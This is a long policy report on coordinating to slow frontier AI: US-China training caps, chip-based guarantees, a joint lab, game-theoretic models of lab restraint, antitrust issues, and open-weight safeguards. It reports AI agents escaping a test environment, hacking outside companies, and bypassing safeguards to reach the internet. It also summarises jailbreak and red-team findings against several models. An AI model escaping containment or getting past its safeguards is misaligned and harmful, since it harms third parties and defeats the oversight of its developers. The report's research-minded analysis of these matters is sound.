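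So November's most concrete result rests on an American official's description. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

### From warnings to shared research

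*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, gives a fuller agenda than either official text. The two countries would first agree on which kinds of model behaviour count as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what to do if one side fails to report. Bessent's list includes checks on advanced systems before release, and the Caixin article also recommends discussing what developers must do before release. China's official summary did not mention pre-release checks, but the two sides' interests seem to overlap here.

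A common scale of risk would require some shared research, since the two countries would have to test models in the same way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Sharing it requires little trust because each side can repeat the other's tests on its own models. If one side stopped contributing, the other could stop too, and both would keep what they had learned.

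Sharing tests is difficult because the most useful ones also reveal the most. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid contains instructions for doing it. The former American officials in Chow's article see the exchange of information as a reason to talk, since it would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably realize this too, and may therefore share less.

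### A cap on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much more drastic plan, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think that superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction.

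The plan limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

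Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use half of that. At this rate, 16 chips would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

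To check compliance, the coalition would first locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity consumption, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Inspectors with physical access would determine whether the chips at each site were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of these inspections.

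The coalition would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, and after four years 16 chips would do the work of about 1,300. A single advance can also bring a large gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Without a research ban, the coalition would have to keep lowering its thresholds, eventually far enough that it had to monitor home computers.

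If a country broke the agreement, members would apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then use any other means they had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. This last step resembles the sabotage in MAIM, but a numerical cap would be a clearer line for governments to enforce than "fully automated AI research."

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and could admit others. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips or the machines for making them. Scher and colleagues think these countries have to be included, because a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

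### Rules built into chips

A cap needs inspectors because an ordinary chip performs any calculation its owner wants. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explores chips that would do part of the inspectors' work. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant casing with a secure processor that checks the chip's tasks against a set of rules. The processor could block forbidden tasks, or it could only produce a trustworthy record of what the chip had done and leave enforcement to governments. Governments would change the rules through updates that carry the required digital signatures.

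One possible rule would keep a newly trained model locked until every party had received a copy. If the chips worked as intended, this would address Fearon's commitment problem, because a state that was pulling ahead wouldn't have to promise restraint. Its advantage would end once the others had the model, so it would also have less reason to hurry. In Gan's model of competing companies, immediate publication slowed every company to the coordinated pace for the same reason.

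Another rule would require several states to approve a large training run before it began. If both the United States and China had to approve, each could use its veto to stop a dangerous run or to extract concessions on trade. If any three of five states could approve a run, no single state could block it. But the United States and China could then be outvoted on a matter that each regards as vital, and it's hard to imagine either accepting that.

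Both countries would need to believe that the chips contained no hidden functions. China would probably not trust a locking device designed in America, and Americans would have the same doubts about one from Huawei. An open design would help, with both sides free to take apart chips chosen at random. The two countries' chip industries are becoming more separate. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy because China wants to build its own.

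Existing chips are another problem because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025, nine times as many as OpenAI used. If every new chip carried the device from today and the world's stock kept tripling each year, the old chips would make up less than 4 percent of the total after three years, but somebody would still have to find them and either fit them with the device or scrap them.

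### One laboratory for both countries

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries share both AI models and the compute for running them. Sharing only the models would leave the countries unequal. The United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance and China has 15 percent, so the United States could run five times as many copies.

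Goldstein and Salib start from the danger that a country losing the race will attack before its rival wins. Nuclear powers reduced a similar danger by limiting their weapons, which also saved money. But Goldstein and Salib consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter", because the models with military uses are the same ones that could cure diseases and create enormous wealth. They find sharing more promising because copying a model costs almost nothing. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

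A promise to share would not be enough, since a country could hand over an inferior model and secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to merge a leading laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that is clearly the best in the world. The governments would direct their AI investments to it, and it would pay the highest salaries and own the most compute. It would train a single base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the compute for running models about equally.

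If that division covered all the AI compute in both countries, each would end up with 45 percent of the world's total, and the United States would have to give up two-fifths of its compute. If it covered only the joint laboratory's chips, the United States would give up less, but most of its advantage would remain.

Goldstein and Salib count on the joint laboratory's quality to prevent cheating, because a secret national project would have fewer good researchers and less compute and so should fall behind. But such a project could train each new joint model further on its own chips and always be slightly ahead. This is tolerable if a little extra training brings only a small advantage that disappears with the next joint release. If AI systems are doing the research, though, a few months of extra work might bring a large advantage. Goldstein and Salib don't discuss what either country should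 do if it catches the other doing this, or what anyone else would receive.

### Cheating and hidden progress

To enforce any limit on training, inspectors would have to detect projects that use a tiny share of a country's compute. By the figures above, China has around 2.4 million H100-equivalents. A secret site with 10,000 of them, or 0.4 percent, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in under eight months. Inspectors who had accounted for 99 percent of China's chips could still miss it. An American site of that size would be an even smaller share of American compute.

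The best reply is that inspectors can use evidence other than counts. A secret project needs power, cooling, supplies and skilled people, and it has to stay hidden for months. If there were a 10 percent chance each month that a whistleblower, a spy or unusual electricity use exposed it, the chance of discovery within eight months would be 57 percent. Whether that deters a government depends on the penalty and on how much the government expects to gain. It might not deter a state that believed superintelligence would be decisive.

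Better algorithms are much easier to hide than chips, because a new training method may fit in a short document. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. This argument is getting weaker as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments must control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In 2025 they thought their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that technical progress could undermine it.

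In a joint laboratory, researchers from both countries would learn of each new method as it was discovered. Goldstein and Salib consider such leaks between rivals an advantage.

### Whether the two governments could deliver

The American government is divided about how far to cooperate with China on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, shortly before agreeing to the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports the talks but wrote that they must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong rules that suppress the technology.

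Chinese officials first dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering meant to preserve the American lead. But in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders can't take the danger seriously, though China has not offered to limit its own training runs.

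Supporters of a joint regime reply that political will can appear quickly after a frightening event, and that it helps to have a plan ready. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later. The events of 2026 fit the first stage of such a plan but offer less support for the second. A cap or division of compute would mostly concern chips, but the United States tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Huxiu reports that American negotiators had kept chip controls off the agenda in September.

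Even if the American government wanted a joint laboratory, it would have to get American companies to take part. The Chinese Communist Party can give orders to DeepSeek, but an American president who promised China a share in OpenAI would need the company's consent or a law to compel it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for only 28 percent of the compute used by the five leading American developers. If the others stayed independent, the joint laboratory might not be the best in the world, and China would have little reason to rely on it. To prevent this, Washington would have to restrain the other developers or outspend them.

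A cap on training would be easier to impose on companies, because they all depend on large data centres that inspectors can visit. The government would only have to stop the laboratories from using their chips in certain ways, without running the laboratories itself. But it would have to override some of the most valuable firms in the country, and their owners would fight it in the courts and in Congress.

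### The rest of the world, and the two governments themselves

About a fifth of the world's people live in the United States and China. Under a condominium, these two states, the world's strongest, would set and enforce limits for everyone else. Scher and colleagues would reply that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere, so a halt protects even those who had no part in the decision. This seems a fair defence of a limit that the two powers also apply to themselves, but it can't justify a joint laboratory that gives them the best AI in the world and promises nothing to everyone else.

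More members would make the arrangement more legitimate but slower to act. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small, at least at first, so that it can act faster. The Yuyuan Tantian agenda would let more countries be heard, while Kratsios rejects global governance, so the two governments may disagree about whether outsiders should take part at all. Other countries might have enough leverage to demand a role.

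The last objection is that a joint regime would help both governments stay in power. Tracking researchers and monitoring data centres would give them tools they could turn against critics. Goldstein and Salib say their laboratory would preserve the existing balance of power and tailor each model to its country's political context and values, which they present as a benefit. For a Chinese dissident, this would mean American researchers were helping to build the Communist Party's AI.

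Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some of this risk, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. A cap has one advantage over a joint laboratory in this respect, because it denies both governments new capabilities while also restraining their rivals. But a council of two would also decide when the danger had passed, and both members might find reasons to keep the restrictions.

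## Restraint among a few frontier developers

Frontier AI companies could slow down without waiting for a treaty between governments. Each has a reason not to, because a company that races while the others hold back can take their customers and perhaps gain a lasting lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma. But these companies face the same choice with every new model, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile.

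### When holding back pays

Suppose *n* equal companies agree to advance slowly, and share a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the profits of the AI market. Each gets 1/*n*. A company that breaks the agreement takes the whole prize once. Cooperation then ends, everybody races, and nobody makes a profit again. If *d* is the discount factor, holding back forever is worth

1/*n* + *d*/*n* + *d*²/*n* + … = 1 / (*n*(1 − *d*)),

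while cheating is worth 1. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if

*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two companies need a discount factor of at least 0.5. Five need 0.8, because each has a smaller share to lose.

A period here is the time the others take to notice cheating and respond. Suppose five companies value profits a year away at 70 percent of profits today. If cheating stays hidden for a year, *d* is 0.7 and the agreement fails, but detection within three months raises *d* to about 0.91, which is enough for the agreement to hold.

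In an AI race, cheating might also win for good. Say that with probability *q* the cheat gains a lead that nobody can close and keeps the whole prize in every later period. Cheating is then worth 1 + *qd*/(1 − *d*), and the condition becomes

*d* ≥ (1 − 1/*n*) / (1 − *q*).

| Companies | Discount factor needed, *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.3 | Restraint fails at any patience once *q* reaches |
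|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Fails | Fails | 0.20 |

Once *q* reaches 1/*n*, the required discount factor is at least 1, but any company that prefers earlier profits has a discount factor below 1. Even an extremely patient company is choosing between a guaranteed share of 1/*n* and a chance *q* of having everything.

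This favours small clubs. An agreement between two companies can survive almost a 50 percent chance that cheating wins the race, while an agreement among five can survive less than a 20 percent chance. It also suggests that a club will be weakest near the end of a race. When AI does most AI research, a head start of a few months is more likely to become permanent, so an agreement that worked for years could fail just as the most dangerous systems came within reach. If every company knew which round would be the last, the agreement would fail even sooner. No company would keep it in that round, so the threat of ending it would not deter cheating in the round before, and so on back to the present. No company knows which model will be decisive, which probably helps the agreement last.

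Real companies are unequal. A company with a share *s* of the prize has reason to cheat once its own *q* reaches *s*. If each company's share of the prize matched its share of the compute used by the five leading American developers, this threshold would be 28 percent for OpenAI and 10 percent for SpaceXAI. The smallest member has the least to lose by cheating, but it is also the least likely to win that way.

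The punishment in the model is too harsh, since companies can make money while racing. If each of the five still earned 0.1 per period after the agreement collapsed, they would need a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.8, even with *q* at zero. But the model also leaves out catastrophe. If cheating had a 30 percent chance of destroying everything, including the cheat's own winnings, five very patient companies could tolerate a *q* of 29 percent instead of 20.

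*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the classic model of an AI race. In the model, teams gain speed by skimping on safety, and the first to finish determines the risk for everyone. The danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In the repeated game, by contrast, restraint depends on being able to see what rivals do.

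### The pacing proposals of 2026

During 2026 the main American developers repeatedly said that they might need to slow down, and usually that they should do so together. In June, Anthropic warned that AI could be designing and training its own successors within two years and called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

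"Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, appeared a week after that disclosure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter and that several of Anthropic's founders signed it. OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

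The chief executives went further in September. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry had to slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported the essay the day it appeared. After Anthropic's June proposal, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Musk would never take part. Musk's support is weak evidence against that prediction, since endorsing a slowdown is much easier than slowing down.

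*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Companies would be barred from using a significantly stronger model to improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. The government could block the training or release of models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

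Several of these measures would make restraint easier in the repeated game. Evaluators inside the companies would help others discover cheating sooner. A waiting period would reduce *q*, because the leader could not immediately use its best model to get further ahead. The power to block a release would reduce the prize.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies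 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's delay of a training run looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so its methods can keep improving.

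In the same model, a waiting period on the use of companies' best AI models seems to delay progress more than a late start on the next one. If companies observed a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and to cover every incremental improvement.

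Anthropic's delay could still be useful despite the two or three days, because six weeks of work on security could prevent a theft. But it is little evidence of whether a club can hold together, since Anthropic acted alone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September, this time after an internal model had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. Neither company made its delay depend on what the other did, so neither has yet had to decide whether to punish a cheat.

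Amodei also relies partly on what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could work without any agreement, because safety would help a company recruit. It probably works best for practices that place little burden on a company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's lead also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence faster.

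### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

Economists use the condition *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n* to study price-fixing. Cartels and safety pacts both last longer if they have few members, who can catch cheats quickly and punish them. American antitrust law generally allows a company to slow down on its own, but an agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal.

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the chief executives' public statements of 12 September were the main part of an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the agreement began with the July letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to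 unilaterally slow" development. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Public support from three executives for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, especially since the later delays had different causes. But a lawsuit can discourage companies from talking even if it fails. A more detailed agreement would be easier for its members to enforce, but also easier to attack in court. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver.

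Such a waiver has some support in Congress. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate in this way.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance would help. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. Guidance is easier to change than a statute if the technology develops in unexpected ways. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress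 competition.

Another pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case involving the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. A pact to slow AI research would rest on a similar argument, so companies would find it easier to defend sharing test methods or incident reports, which needn't reduce competition much, than a promise to train more slowly. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

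A law that set the same pace for everyone would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this solution, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe. But President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation.

### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

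*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. An established company can afford audits and lawyers that a new competitor can't, so it may gain from rules that also cost it money. The administration has called the companies' attempt to get an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

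Critics of the industry's power share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A slower race tends to preserve the existing order. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company raised a record $81 billion in its stock-market debut on 19 November, less than two weeks before Amodei published the plan.

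The plan's details fit the charge less well. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company writing a law to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also most burden the company with the strongest model, which at the time was Anthropic. But mandatory testing could still burden a smaller company trying to reach the frontier.

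The capture argument is stronger against an exemption than against a law. Congress would have to pass a law, and an outside agency would enforce it. Under an exemption, the leading companies could agree on the pace among themselves, and a newcomer might have to accept a limit it had no part in setting.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

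The repeated game partly supports that decision. Restraint lasts in the game because each company would start racing if another did, and a company that promises to pause whatever happens can no longer make that threat. But a company that drops its promise before the others have agreed to anything has returned to racing. The company's September appeal for a common pace would have been more convincing if it had still been bound by its own promise.

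### With Chinese developers outside

Even a perfectly loyal club of American companies would have Chinese competitors. Suppose that while the club holds back, there is a chance *h* in each period that an outsider takes the whole prize. Ignoring the possibility that a member could win for good by cheating, the condition for restraint becomes

*d*(1 − *h*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Outside competition has the same effect as impatience, because it makes the future rewards of restraint less certain. With a discount factor of 0.9, five companies will hold back only if *h* is at most about 11 percent, and three will hold back only if it is at most about 26 percent.

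How long the club could hold back depends on its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months. If the 60-to-90-day wait delayed the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months and Chinese developers didn't slow down, it would use up between half and about 70 percent of that average lead. A second measure with the same effect would probably use up the rest. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers depended on American advances, because they would then slow down too.

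Amodei thinks the United States has time to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to preserve its lead by keeping export controls on chips. He also wants it to coordinate with China on safety, but he opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then seek an agreement between the two governments. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

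An American club could limit how fast its members trained new models and how they used their best ones for research, probably for months rather than years. It would have no control over Chinese companies' research or the safeguards on their open-weight models. Some members might also use Chinese progress as a reason to leave. A company that wanted to race could point to any strong new Chinese model, and the other members would struggle to tell whether it was worried about Chinese competition or about competition from them.

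## When the least careful developer sets the level of protection

Even if every American developer kept its promises, a criminal whom all of them refused could turn to somebody else's model. Protection against misuse may therefore depend less on the average developer than on the most careless one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave this kind of problem its name. Economists had usually assumed that people's contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer described two other rules:

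weakest-link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

best-shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the individual contributions and *X* is the amount of the good that everybody gets. If each landowner on a low island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everybody can use the best one they find, even if the other laboratories fail.

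Misuse of AI is a weakest-link problem when an attacker needs only one system that is both capable and poorly guarded. A weak model adds little danger even if its developer has no safeguards. The weakest-link rule fits a single catastrophic attack better than spam or petty fraud, where the harm grows with the total amount of misuse and every developer's safeguards count. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats the rule as the extreme case of a broader class of "weaker-link" goods. Protection against AI misuse probably belongs in that broader class. Some attackers will never find the worst-guarded system, or won't be able to run it, so other developers' safeguards still have some value.

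People are less tempted to leave the work to others under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who does less also lowers their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in the laboratory and found the most free riding under the best-shot rule. But an AI developer has less reason to be careful than a landowner on the island, because carelessness saves it money and may attract customers, while most of the damage falls on strangers. Careful developers may also relax, since being more careful than the worst developer gives them little extra protection.

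### One bad member or many good ones

If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of a serious safeguard failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table sets *p* at 5 percent and varies two of the assumptions. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Developers | All at 5%, independent | One at 40%, the rest at 5% | All at 5%, partly shared | All at 5%, fully shared |
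|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.75% | 43% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 51% | 13% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 77% | 36% | 5% |

The number of developers affects the total risk, but one careless developer can affect it more. Five developers, one of them careless, are as risky as fourteen careful ones. If the four careful developers halved their own risk, the total would fall only from 51 to 46 percent. If the careless one instead met their original standard, the total would fall to 22.6 percent.

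The last two columns cover correlated failures. In the "partly shared" column, each developer has a 3 percent chance of failing through a weakness that all of them have, and the remaining risk is its own. Correlation makes it less likely that any developer will fail, because failures tend to happen together. But the careful developers then fail along with the careless one, and improving the least careful developer helps less. Shared weaknesses do exist. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method that worked against the best-defended systems, producing universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests.

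There can be more AI developers than poles. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. Together with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that makes at least ten companies in a world with two state poles. Few of these companies are poles themselves, but any of them could be the least careful developer that sets the level of protection. The duopoly has one advantage here because two governments have authority over all of them.

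### How safeguards compare

Developers differ much more in their safeguards than in what their models can do. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

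Government testers had similar experiences with other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, but UK AISI got past those refusals with little effort.

Anthropic also tested Z.ai's next model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but the result agrees with what SaferAI found for the older model.

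American developers are not uniformly careful either. The Next Web also reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That count doesn't measure how often the safeguards fail or how much harm an attacker could do before the developer noticed.

Companies' published policies differ too. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. When early tests could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

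A model that refuses everything also turns away people trying to fix the same flaws, which is why Anthropic describes cybersecurity as especially hard to safeguard. But the differences above are too large to be mostly a matter of taste, and they change what a capability score means. Official testers usually switch off the safeguards of closed American models to measure their full ability. A criminal using the public version therefore gets less ability than the score suggests, while one who downloads an open model gets that model's full ability. As Henry Papadatos of SaferAI puts it, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A model half a year behind the frontier may be more useful to an attacker than the leading one.

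### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban customers, fix failed safeguards and withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

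In the formula above, an open-weight model capable enough to cause a disaster has a long-run failure chance close to 100 percent. The total is then also close to 100 percent, however careful everyone else is. The date when open models become that capable therefore matters most.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen add that the company built in systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. TechInformed reports that Moonshot instead chose a custom licence for Kimi K3. A stricter licence can restrain companies that fear being sued, but criminals can ignore it.

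Removing dangerous material from the training data is one safeguard that stays with a model's weights, because the model never learns the material. In October, UK AISI found that this worked well for models of proteins, but that the protection did not reliably survive further training.

Open weights also have benefits, some of them for security. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model later. Open models are also cheap. UK AISI spent about $85 on one long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6, and it estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices help both defenders and criminals who have little money.

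### The adaptation buffer

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, also want a lasting nonproliferation regime that would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by controlling chips, protecting weights and strengthening safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks this would fail. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so governments can watch the few organisations that can afford it. But the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so more developers can reach a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

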